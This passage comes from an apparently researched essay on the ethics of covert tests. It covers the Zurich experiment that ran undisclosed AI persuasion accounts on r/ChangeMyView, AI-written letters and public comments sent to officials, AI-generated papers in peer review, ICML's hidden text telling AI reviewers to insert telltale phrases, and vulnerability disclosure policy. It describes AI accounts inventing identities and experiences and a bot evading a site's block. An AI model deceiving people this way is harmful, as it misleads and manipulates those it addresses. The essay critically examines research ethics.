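The number of threads is less certain. According to the draft, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478, but the experiment was still running when they wrote it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a later study of the released comments, found 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. This thread count is probably closer to the full number, although the archive is missing some comments. The archive also covers five Reddit forums, so a few of the threads may not have been on r/ChangeMyView.

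The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit itself, however, stopped most of the accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, while the other 13 continued. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else.

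### The ethics committee's advice

The researchers told the forum that their university's ethics board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. According to the university, however, an ethics committee had considered the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee gave non-binding advice that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

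Reddit requires its users to follow the rules of each forum as well as its own, so the last recommendation covered r/ChangeMyView's ban on undisclosed AI content. The researchers broke that rule with every comment. They also told participants nothing until the experiment was over. That counts as informing them as much as possible only if one assumes the experiment had to be covert.

The plan may also have changed after the review. In *META*, a post to members, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) said that the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without going back to it. If so, the committee never considered the study's profiling of strangers.

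It is unclear whose study it was. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards, that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. But the draft relies on the university's approval, and the ethics commission told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. If the principal investigator was the lead researcher, it is hard to see what warning a former employee could achieve. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, said she would first have to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

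### What happened afterwards

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, explaining the study, listing their accounts and linking to the draft. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they wanted to debrief the forum's members and were surprised at how negatively the moderators reacted.

The moderators complained to the university. They asked it to apologize publicly, review how the study had been approved, advise against publication, and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before any study that involves interacting with users. The ethics commission reported the warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments, but it did not think the harm justified suppressing the results.

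On 26 April the moderators told the members about the experiment. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, without saying what the demands were. Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and a spokesperson later told Research Live that the company had refined its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

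The researchers dropped their plan to publish and, after defending the study, issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They have stayed anonymous. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. Such threats are a vile response to a research method, and they give future researchers a reason to disclose their experiments later or not at all.

### The researchers' defence

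AI persuasion could do serious harm, so its effects need to be measured. The Zurich researchers defended their deception on the usual ground that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. They added that earlier experiments had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid volunteers. If AI accounts can win arguments undetected on a well-run forum, platforms and the public need to know before a hostile government uses such accounts.

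The researchers could also say that they chose a forum where the intrusion was unusually small, since its members ask strangers to change their minds. Nobody who posts an opinion there can complain that a reply tried to persuade them, and a good argument is no worse if a machine wrote it. The accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that an ethics committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. At the end they disclosed the experiment themselves, though they could have deleted the accounts and said nothing.

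The researchers' university agreed that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told The Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, still thought that the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge AI poses.

### The moderators' reply

The moderators replied that members had agreed to argue with people. The forum bans undisclosed AI because it is meant to be "a decidedly human space", and the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Members who posted an opinion about, say, teachers' pay also hadn't agreed to let a stranger compile a profile of their age, race and politics.

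The moderators also denied that the study was necessary. OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. That method isn't a complete substitute, because it can't test whether someone who believes they are talking to a rape survivor will change their mind. Still, one moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that they gladly provide data and help, especially to researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The moderator objected both to manipulating members and to the failure to ask.

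Their most important point was that an experiment on a community affects more people than those who reply to it. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Her concern applies even at the researchers' figure of 10 to 15 comments a day. A member who learns about the experiment can't tell which of last winter's moving stories were true and has reason to doubt the next one, just as the kernel's developers had reason to doubt 435 patches.

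Perhaps some of this trust was misplaced, and a defender of the experiment might say that members are better off without it. But the moderators already knew that bots were a threat, which is why they had a rule against them. Members could have learned how easily AI passes for human from a much less intimate demonstration, with no invented victims of sexual abuse.

The claim that researchers had checked every comment is also weaker than it sounds. Munger points out that the plan they registered in advance allowed the check to take place "before or shortly after" a comment appeared. A member might have read a harmful comment before any researcher did. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, so the researchers either didn't check that comment properly or thought it was acceptable.

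### What the released comments show

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used it to measure how common different tactics were. They had a language model label each comment and compared samples of its labels with human judgements. The model agreed closely with two human annotators on the most difficult categories, but Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the examples in that comparison to improve the instructions.

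In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of abuse. Two-thirds of the comments either did this or referred to the identity of the person or group under discussion. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which the AI model writing them did not have. The rape survivor and the trauma counsellor were therefore extreme cases of something the accounts did routinely. If the labels are roughly right, a reviewer who wanted to exclude invented experience would have had to reject most of the comments.

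The model detected disagreement or correction in 93 percent of the comments, so the accounts were not simply flattering people. It also detected some form of concession or agreement in 73 percent, so most comments must have contained both. Three-quarters cited an outside source of authority, such as a law or a report. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies, in which human commenters on the same forum appealed to authority in fewer than half of their comments. They did not compare the accounts' comments with human replies from the same threads, so some of the difference could come from the topics or from how the earlier studies defined their terms.

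Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for arguments that exploit common errors of reasoning. The most frequent, in 44 percent of comments, was using a vivid case as evidence that something is common. Their abstract lists confirmation bias first among the prevalent triggers, but they found it in only 24 percent of comments, behind four other errors. People also make these errors in honest arguments, so the figures alone do not prove manipulation. The invented experience is more serious because readers could not check it and had good reason to believe it on a forum that bans undisclosed AI.

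### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors write most of its rules, although the Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers. Under their policy that Wikipedia is not a laboratory, researchers may freely analyse articles and discussions but may not run projects that disrupt the community or damage articles, even temporarily. Those who do can lose their right to edit. Under the same policy, anyone planning something potentially controversial should first raise it on the Village pump, a public discussion page. Researchers should also describe their affiliations and intentions on their user pages, and respect editors who ask not to be research subjects.

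Under this policy, researchers couldn't plant a false date in an article to see how long it stayed up, even if they meant to correct it within the hour, because a reader might look up the date before then.

Wikipedia, the kernel project and r/ChangeMyView all welcome research on their public records and rule out covert deception. For other research, the kernel project requires the agreement of each developer involved, Wikipedia calls for a public discussion, and r/ChangeMyView leaves the decision to its moderators.

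Reading public records can also cause harm, even though it doesn't change the discussion being studied. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose researchers had ethical approval but retracted it after complaints that it distressed the community it studied.

### The case for collective consent

The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities. The rule was originally meant for rural villages but also applies to schools, where researchers ask the administration first. She thinks the Zurich researchers should likewise have asked the moderators for consent, because moderators have taken on the duty of protecting the forum and enforcing its rules.

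One reason for this rule is that some of what a test puts at risk belongs to the members jointly. Suppose a member of r/ChangeMyView volunteers to argue with hidden AI accounts for a month. She can accept the risk of being fooled herself, but she can't accept it for the people who read the thread, or agree on their behalf to weaken their confidence that the forum is for humans. If anyone can agree to that, it has to be the members together or somebody acting for them.

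Another reason is that the volunteers built what the researchers want to use. The Zurich team needed a forum where strangers argue politely and admit when they have changed their minds. Such forums are rare, and this one exists in large part because of its moderators' unpaid work. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemned the experiment partly for undermining the forum's ability to host civil debate. It also pointed to Reddit communities that work with scientists, including AskHistorians, a history forum with its own policy for researchers.

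Reddit's moderators do not run the site's servers, but their refusal has some force because Reddit's own terms back each forum's rules. The Linux maintainers had no such contract, but they could refuse to accept the university's code. Both groups could penalize the researchers, but only after the damage was done.

### Who speaks for a community

On Reddit, whoever creates a forum becomes its first moderator, and the moderators then choose their successors. Members who dislike their decisions can leave or start a rival forum, but they can't vote the moderators out. It would therefore be strange if a few volunteers could agree on behalf of four million people to let a university deceive them.

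Moderators need much less authority to refuse a test than to agree to one, because a wrong refusal loses the researchers one site and leaves members unaffected, while a wrong agreement exposes people who never had a say. A refusal should therefore be enough to rule out a deceptive test, but permission should be only one of the requirements for running it. Sen and colleagues similarly regard a representative's consent as one layer of protection, alongside limits on risk and a chance for individuals to opt out.

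Members can't easily opt out of a test they don't know is under way, and they will disagree about whether to have one. Some who enjoy having their views challenged might be delighted to argue with a machine, while others go to the forum to get away from machines. The moderators could ask all members whether researchers may run one covert test, within published limits, at some point next year. Members who objected could add their names to a list that the AI accounts would have to check before replying, much as some Wikipedia editors opt out of research. This would be far better than asking nobody, although people on the list could still read the accounts' comments in other threads, and a vote attracts the most active members.

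Wu and Lu did not ask permission because they thought asking would spoil the test, as it sometimes would. But the hospital in the earlier example can keep a penetration test secret from its staff as long as someone in charge knows about it, and a forum could do the same. If researchers want to know whether ordinary members notice AI accounts, they can tell all the moderators. If they want to test the moderators, they can tell one or two of them, though those moderators would then have the unpleasant job of misleading their colleagues for a few weeks.

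The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they would have refused the Zurich researchers permission. The researchers could still have studied covert persuasion by looking for a more willing forum or recruiting people to a new one. They could also have studied it without a forum, as Kalla (2026) did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla assigned 3,160 participants to chatbots, some of which quietly argued against the participants' views on an economic policy.

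Testing only willing communities has a scientific drawback. The forums that agree may be the ones with the most confident moderators and the best defences, so the results could make forums in general look safer than they are. Attackers don't limit themselves to forums that agree to be tested. Researchers can report this bias and ask forums why they refused, but they can't remove it without testing forums that said no.

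A refusal should count for less when the moderators are the suspected problem. Suppose the moderators of a residents' forum are secretly taking money from a road's builder to promote the road. They would have a strong reason to refuse a test of whether the forum removes paid posts. But the ordinary members have done nothing wrong, and they would still be reading what the researchers' fifty accounts posted. The researchers could start with the forum's public posts, which they may read without the moderators' permission.

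## Public institutions: whether accountability replaces permission

Moderators who take bribes have a bad reason to refuse a test, but they are volunteers and owe outsiders very little. Officials owe the public a great deal more. A city council spends residents' money and makes decisions that bind them, and if it treats some of them unfairly, its own officials are the last people who should decide whether anyone may check. Researchers who test public bodies uninvited can therefore offer a defence that the Zurich team could not:

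1. Public bodies answer to the public for how they do their work.
2. Some of their failures show only when officials don't know that anyone is testing them.
3. Officials who could refuse a test could use that power to hide those failures.
4. So researchers who test a public body on the public's behalf don't need its permission.

People have long used this sort of reasoning to catch discrimination, and it works well there, but it is much less clear that it works for testing whether officials can recognise a fake.

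### Housing testers and audit studies

In a housing test, two people of different races separately ask a landlord about the same apartments and compare the answers. Neither intends to move in. The group Housing Opportunities Made Equal did this at two of Havens Realty's apartment complexes outside Richmond, Virginia. According to Quimbee's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, Havens told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no vacancies, but told Kent Willis, who was white, that it had some.

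In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Coleman, a tester, could sue even though she hadn't wanted an apartment. The Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing, so a landlord who lies to a tester because of her race injures her, whatever her reason for asking. Willis, another tester, had no such claim because Havens had told him the truth.

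The Havens case rests on a duty that landlords owe to everyone who asks. It can't rest on the accountability of public bodies, because Havens was a private company. Testers are useful because a breach of that duty is hard to see. Coleman alone would have been told that the buildings were full and would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

Audit studies apply the same method to officials. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe earlier studies in which researchers emailed legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim aliases and compared the reply rates. The argument from accountability fits these studies well because constituents are entitled to equal treatment, and a legislator who knew which emails were the test could answer all of them. The emails can also be short and routine, since only the name has to vary.

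### Emails to 7,132 legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner borrowed this method to test whether legislators would respond differently to machine-written letters. They had in mind a 2017 Federal Communications Commission consultation that drew 21.7 million comments. Only 6 percent were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect. A language model can make detection harder by writing a different letter each time.

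Undergraduate assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program alternated between the students' letters and GPT-3's, sending 32,398 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, or four to five each. The researchers treated a reply as a sign that the office had found the letter credible.

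Legislators' overall reply rate was about 2 percentage points lower for the AI-written emails than for the human-written ones. The rates were virtually identical on guns and health care. The AI-written emails had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their rate was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Kreps and Kriner concluded that legislators found the AI's letters almost as credible as the human ones. They may be right, but a reply is weak evidence of belief, since staff may politely answer anything that resembles a letter. The students' letters weren't from real constituents either, so the experiment couldn't show whether an office can tell a real constituent from an invented one. It did show that GPT-3's letters fared about as well as the students', which matters because GPT-3 could write them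 much faster.

In follow-up exchanges, legislators described some of the clues they had noticed. At least one became suspicious of a letter that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. Others replied quite personally. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* describes an AI letter from a supposed 15-year-old girl with a pregnant friend. An official who answers that letter with care has done the job well, and has the same reason to feel misused as the forum member who comforted the invented divorcee.

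### A thousand comments about Medicaid

A year earlier, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had tested a federal agency's consultation on Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss described to the Harvard Gazette (2020) the effort of gathering good comments from constituents, and wanted agencies to understand how easily bots could swamp those comments.

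*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes the method in full. Weiss, its author, trained GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, with the place names changed to Idaho's. The model generated 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A bot submitted these over four days in October 2019, and they made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the agency received.

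After 897 comments, the website stopped responding to Weiss's laptop. Weiss had planned for this, and the bot sent the remaining 104 through other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. It isn't clear whether the agency or a company that helped to run the site imposed the block. There is also no sign that anybody had noticed anything odd about the text.

Weiss also asked 108 online workers to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. But they weren't officials, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Agency staff reading all the comments might have noticed that more than half ended in one of ten three-character codes.

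The codes were meant to help the agency remove the comments afterwards. On the first business day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency about the test, withdrew all 1,001 comments, and supplied lists of the false and genuine comments. The agency was understanding and agreed to disregard the false ones. The cleanup worked well, but it depended on the consultation having a closing date and a numbered file. A false impression of what voters want, once formed by a legislator, could not be removed in the same way.

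Weiss should probably have stopped when he was blocked. By then the site had accepted 897 comments, and one more from Seattle would have been enough to show how easy the block was to evade. Some of the comments also contained invented testimony, including from a diabetic parent and a social worker with 35 years' experience. Anyone could download comments while the consultation was open, so an advocacy group might have quoted the social worker before Weiss withdrew the comment.

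### Is gullibility a failure?

A legislator who ignores letters from people with Muslim names has wronged them, but it is hard to identify anyone who is wronged when a legislator answers a letter from someone who doesn't exist. Most people want their representative to take constituents at their word, and an office that demanded proof of address before replying would annoy far more voters than it protected.

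The remedies also differ. When an audit study exposes discrimination, officials can fix it by answering everyone, and nobody loses anything. The remedy for gullibility is suspicion, which also falls on genuine writers. The workers in Weiss's survey mistook one in three genuine comments for a bot's. They often misjudged a comment that misspelled Medicaid as "Medicade" and one whose author had left in a campaign template's "[Insert Comment Here]". If officials learned to distrust such comments, they would mostly be distrusting people who rarely write to the government.

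Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators may have to give less weight to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings. That is reasonable advice, but someone who can write a letter may be unable to attend a meeting because they work evenings. Fake letters may also affect people who never receive one. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study how awareness that AI may have written a letter affects political attitudes and behaviour.

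A defender of the experiments can fairly reply that AI has made letters less reliable whether or not anyone runs such tests, and that legislators are better off knowing. The findings reached people who could act on them when Kreps (2023) took the subject to the US President's science advisers in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*.

The defender can also say that officials are accountable for their competence as well as their fairness, which is right about the systems they run. An agency that runs a consultation should keep a reasonably honest record of it, and should answer for a website that accepts 897 comments from one laptop. But secrecy was hardly necessary to find that failure, because software works the same way whether or not its operators know about the test. If a warning had prompted the agency to install a CAPTCHA, as Weiss recommended, the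 test would have achieved its purpose before it began.

The legislators' case is the reverse. A warning would have changed how their offices read their mail, but the offices' usual habits were mostly good. Neither experiment was like an audit of discrimination, where the officials' conduct is wrong and only secrecy can reveal it.

### What the tests cost

If staff took two minutes to open, read and log each of the 32,398 emails, the work would take about 1,080 hours, or 27 forty-hour weeks of public employees' time. Personal replies would take longer. But the total is only about nine minutes for each of the 7,132 legislators, and audits of discrimination take up staff time in the same way.

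If accountability excuses one research group from asking permission, it excuses all of them. Nine minutes is a trivial amount of time for an office to give to one good study, but a hundred such experiments would take 15 hours from every office. Technology Science, the journal that published Weiss's paper, lists further submissions of machine-written comments among possible future studies. At two minutes each, Weiss's comments would have taken 33 hours at a single agency, which is legally required to consider every relevant comment. The prompt withdrawal of the comments probably saved much of that time.

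False letters also mislead officials about their constituents. The emails sent to legislators argued both sides of each issue, so they may have roughly cancelled out in any count of opinions. But Kreps and Kriner point out that legislators also treat mail as a sign of how much people care about an issue, and letters on both sides of gun control still suggest that voters care about it. That impression is harder to correct across thousands of offices than a comment is to withdraw from a file.

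### AI-written papers with the organisers' agreement

Some more recent tests have targeted academic peer review. Like the officials who read consultation responses, reviewers are busy and have usually assumed that a person wrote what they are reading. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners tested reviewers with permission.

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system that generates a hypothesis, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. The researchers wanted to know whether its papers could pass review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), they first got the cooperation of the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers, and approval from a university ethics board.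 They settled on three papers after discussing with the organisers how to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Everyone agreed beforehand that the researchers would withdraw the papers whatever the reviewers decided.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which, and they could decline to review such papers (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). Two of the three AI-generated papers weren't good enough to be accepted. The third, which reported that a training technique hadn't worked, scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average score needed for acceptance. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). The researchers later published two of its three reviews with the reviewers' permission, and left out the third because that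 reviewer didn't reply.

This was a modest success. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and the researchers had picked the three most promising of about forty ideas, then the best of several papers on each. When they inspected the accepted paper's code, they found that about 57 percent of the test data might also have been in the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Yamada and colleagues' summary of the reviewers' criticisms does not include this problem.

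Asking permission doesn't seem to have weakened the test much. Reviewers who were on their guard still passed the paper, which if anything makes the result more convincing. However, the people most hostile to AI-written papers may have opted out. There was also good reason not to tell reviewers which papers were written by AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that every AI reviewer in its tests penalised papers that disclosed AI had done all the work. Human reviewers may well do the same.

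### Papers without such an agreement

Autoscience, a startup, also submitted papers by its AI system, Carl, to ICLR workshops in 2025. Three of the four were accepted, according to Buntz (2025). Autoscience then withdrew them while the organisers worked out their rules. AI News (2025) reports the withdrawal but mentions no prior agreement with the organisers. Another company, Intology, had its system's papers accepted and was still discussing with workshop organisers whether and how to present them, according to CSPaper's *AI-authored papers*.

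Autoscience's founder told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility" for the systems the company is developing. Volunteer reviewers were therefore helping to establish a commercial product's reputation, perhaps without knowing it. An agreement made after acceptance can determine what happens to the paper, but by then the reviewers have already done the work. Both companies could reply that they were only asking reviewers to judge the science. Autoscience held that a sound result shouldn't be disqualified because of who or what produced it, though it also wanted readers to be able to tell AI work from human work.

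That work has become a serious problem for conferences. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS required that humans write most of the text of its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view. Using detection software and other evidence, NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, and asked for proof that another 123 had complied. The organisers complained that AI-written papers shift the work of checking them onto reviewers. Presumably few of these papers were submitted as tests, but reviewers can't tell a test from a paper written with AI to save effort, and both take the same time to review.

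### Permission from somebody else

In 2026 another machine-learning conference, ICML, ran a covert test of its own reviewers. According to Semafor, the organisers hid text in the papers that instructed any AI model reading them to put telltale phrases in its review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 398 reviewers breaking rules on AI use they had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. Only the reviewers were unaware of the test. It placed no extra burden on honest reviewers, who were reading papers they would have read anyway.

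Most public bodies answer to someone, such as an auditor, an inspector or a committee of legislators, who could approve a test and keep it from the staff. So even if accountability means that the officials under test shouldn't have a veto, it doesn't follow that nobody needs to agree. In Weiss's case, one plausible candidate was the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which his paper cites. The subcommittee published a report on abuse of the comment process at more than a dozen agencies on 24 October 2019, two days before the bot submitted its first comment.

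An undergraduate might have struggled to get a hearing from a Senate subcommittee, and no single body oversees the legislators of fifty states. A university group testing a city's road consultation has less excuse for not seeking permission. It could ask the city's auditor to approve the fifty accounts, keep a list of them, and make sure the council discards their responses before it votes. The auditor couldn't consent for the residents who read the comments, just as a forum's moderators couldn't consent for its members, but someone outside the research group could stop the test.

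Sometimes the overseers will also refuse, or be part of the problem. Researchers with good reason to suspect discrimination then have a strong case for sending a few pairs of short letters that differ only in the sender's name. The same case doesn't justify inventing fifty residents, because a council that believes they are real may have done nothing wrong.

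## Disclosure: whom to tell, when, and how much

If a test leads a council to believe that fifty invented residents are real, the council needs to know the truth, preferably before it votes. Security researchers handle similar news through coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix a weakness, then tell the public after an agreed or announced time.

### From report to publication

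Suppose a researcher discovers that a booking program used by small hotels lets strangers charge guests' cards. She privately reports the flaw to the company that makes the program, including enough detail to reproduce it and the date she intends to publish. The company acknowledges the report, checks it, writes a fix, sometimes with her help, and sends the fix to the hotels. Finally, she publishes the details so hotels know why they should install the fix and other companies can look for the same mistake.

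If the company doesn't answer, she can give it notice and publish anyway. She can also ask for help from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take it on, and then tries to contact the company.

The procedure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Secrecy means telling only the company and letting it choose the date. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, was dissatisfied with the results because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Immediate publication puts far more pressure on the company, but criminals can read about the flaw before any hotel can protect itself. A fixed deadline gives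 the company time to fix the flaw while still putting pressure on it to finish.

CERT/CC (2000) announced a 45-day deadline for publishing vulnerabilities, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes it. The centre publishes whether or not a fix exists, but it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to an industry standard. It thinks large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because people who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the company to act.

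Project Zero gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and later allowed another 30 days for users to install any fix that arrived in time. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and companies had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time, counting short extensions.

In November 2026 Project Zero tightened its rule and now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after the report, with no extra month (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, the period is seven days. Project Zero may publish at once if somebody else has published the details.

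AI is the reason for the change. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days made sense when it was likely to stay undiscovered that long, but AI models now help attackers find the same flaws and can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reason for cutting the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027.

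The two companies disagree on some details. Anthropic gives less serious flaws more time, but Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how soon attackers will find it. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a fix before sharing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero now considers pointless.

Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that staff would put flaws with a deadline ahead of more serious flaws that had none, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. These worries are reasonable. Project Zero's public table, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 resolved reports on 3 November 2026. Companies had resolved 19 of them within 30 days and had taken more than 60 days to resolve 21. Another six reports had passed their deadline without a fix. If companies get no faster, most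 flaws will become public under a 30-day rule before anyone has fixed them.

### A worked comparison

Whether to publish early depends on quantities that nobody can measure well, but invented numbers can show how they interact. Suppose two criminal groups already know about the hotel flaw, and publication would raise the number to 20. Each group defrauds one guest a day. Publication also warns hotels and guests, which prevents half of the fraud. The fix takes 60 days.

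If the researcher waits for the fix, the two groups defraud 2 × 60 = 120 guests. If she publishes at once, 20 groups know the method and the warning prevents half the harm, so they defraud 20 × ½ × 60 = 600. In general, let *K* be the number of attackers who already know, *P* the number who would know after publication, and *w* the share of harm that a warning prevents. Immediate publication does less harm only if *P* × (1 − *w*) is smaller than *K*. Here *P* × (1 − *w*) is 10 and *K* is 2, so she should wait.

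With the same numbers, a deadline can reduce fraud by making the company work faster. Suppose the company would take 200 days without a deadline, during which 400 frauds would occur. If a 90-day deadline persuades it to finish in 60, the total falls to 120. Even if it finishes five days late, the total is only 230, with 180 frauds before the deadline and 50 after. But if the company would have needed 95 days anyway, publishing on day 90 causes 40 extra frauds without making it finish any sooner.

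Suppose the attackers run fake accounts and each misleads one reader a day. Influence operations differ from the hotel flaw in two ways. Most of the attackers already know the method, since companies openly sell fake engagement and anyone with a chatbot can produce fifty opinions about a road. There may also never be a complete fix, because some people will always lie on a forum where strangers can argue. The table shows the effect of raising the number of attackers who already know the method from two to 18, of extending the time without a fix from 60 days to a year, and of doing both.

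| Situation | Harm if researchers stay quiet | Harm if they publish at once |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers know, fix in 60 days | 120 | 600 |
| Most attackers know, fix in 60 days | 1,080 | 600 |
| Few attackers know, no fix for a year | 730 | 3,650 |
| Most attackers know, no fix for a year | 6,570 | 3,650 |

The lack of a fix is not by itself a reason to publish. If few attackers know a method and nobody can stop it, publishing it does harm for as long as the method works. Once attackers already know the method, the lack of a fix becomes a reason to publish, because researchers who stayed silent would be waiting for a fix that isn't coming.

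This result depends heavily on the warning. With 18 attackers who already know, publication is better only if the warning prevents more than a tenth of the harm. A hotel guest can check a card statement, but it is less clear what forum members should do after learning that some of the others may be bots. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that such warnings can make people distrust true information too. In the example, publication spares eight readers a day. If it also led people to dismiss nine honest residents a day as bots, and being dismissed is as bad as being fooled, it would do more harm than good.

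Shevlane and Dafoe also caution against assuming that all attackers know as much as the most capable ones. A foreign intelligence service may have nothing to learn from a university's experiment, but a road builder with a small budget and a grudge against the council might learn a lot. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, partly because social habits are harder to repair than software. Their point about what attackers could learn has weakened since 2020, when few people could produce convincing text by machine, but social habits are still harder to repair than software.

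Researchers can avoid part of this problem by publishing the general result and holding back specific weaknesses. Most attackers already know that AI accounts can pass for residents, and a warning about it needs no technical detail. But suppose the university group discovers that a forum's filter ignores any account more than a year old. Few attackers may know that, and the forum can fix it in an afternoon. The group should treat it as an ordinary security flaw and give the forum time to fix it before publishing.

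Security researchers already disclose the existence of a flaw separately from its details. Since July 2025, Project Zero has disclosed, within about a week of sending a report, which company received it, which product it concerns, and when the deadline falls (Willis, 2025). It keeps the technical description private until later. Security organizations disagree about how much to reveal even then. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it said it would still not publish working attack code, according to Government Technology. Project Zero publishes demonstration code, arguing that defenders can test their systems with it and that attackers would need to do much more work to use it. That argument is probably weaker now that AI can do some of that work.

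### Four recipients

The hotel researcher has only two possible recipients for her disclosure, the company and the public, because she can hardly warn thousands of guests without alerting the criminals too. Researchers who test a forum or a consultation must consider four kinds of recipient, who need different information.

The platform needs the list of test accounts and a technical description of how they got in so that it can remove them, search for others created in the same way, and change its filters or registration process. It may not want anyone else to find out what happened.

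Moderators and staff can act on individual posts, though they can't change the platform's software. A moderator can label a false story, and a council clerk can discard fifty AI-written responses. They need the list of accounts more urgently than anyone, because a council can't easily reverse a vote. They don't need to know which AI model wrote the responses.

Debriefing lets people who were exposed to the test reconsider what they believed, correct anything they repeated to others, complain, or ask the researchers to delete their data. It gives attackers almost no help, because a message such as "the parent you argued with on Tuesday was one of our AI agents" doesn't explain how to fool anyone else. The usual reason for making users wait, that attackers would find out too, therefore mostly doesn't apply to debriefing.

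Public disclosure lets people decide how much weight to give a count of online comments and ask the council what it plans to do about fakes. It also informs other forums and councils, which may have the same weakness. They all need the result and its limits, but not the prompts or the accounts' entire output.

In the road consultation, the group should tell the council's staff and the platform as soon as the test ends. Within a day or two, it should also tell the residents who replied to the accounts. It can publish a report once the forum has had a short, fixed time to repair any specific weakness.

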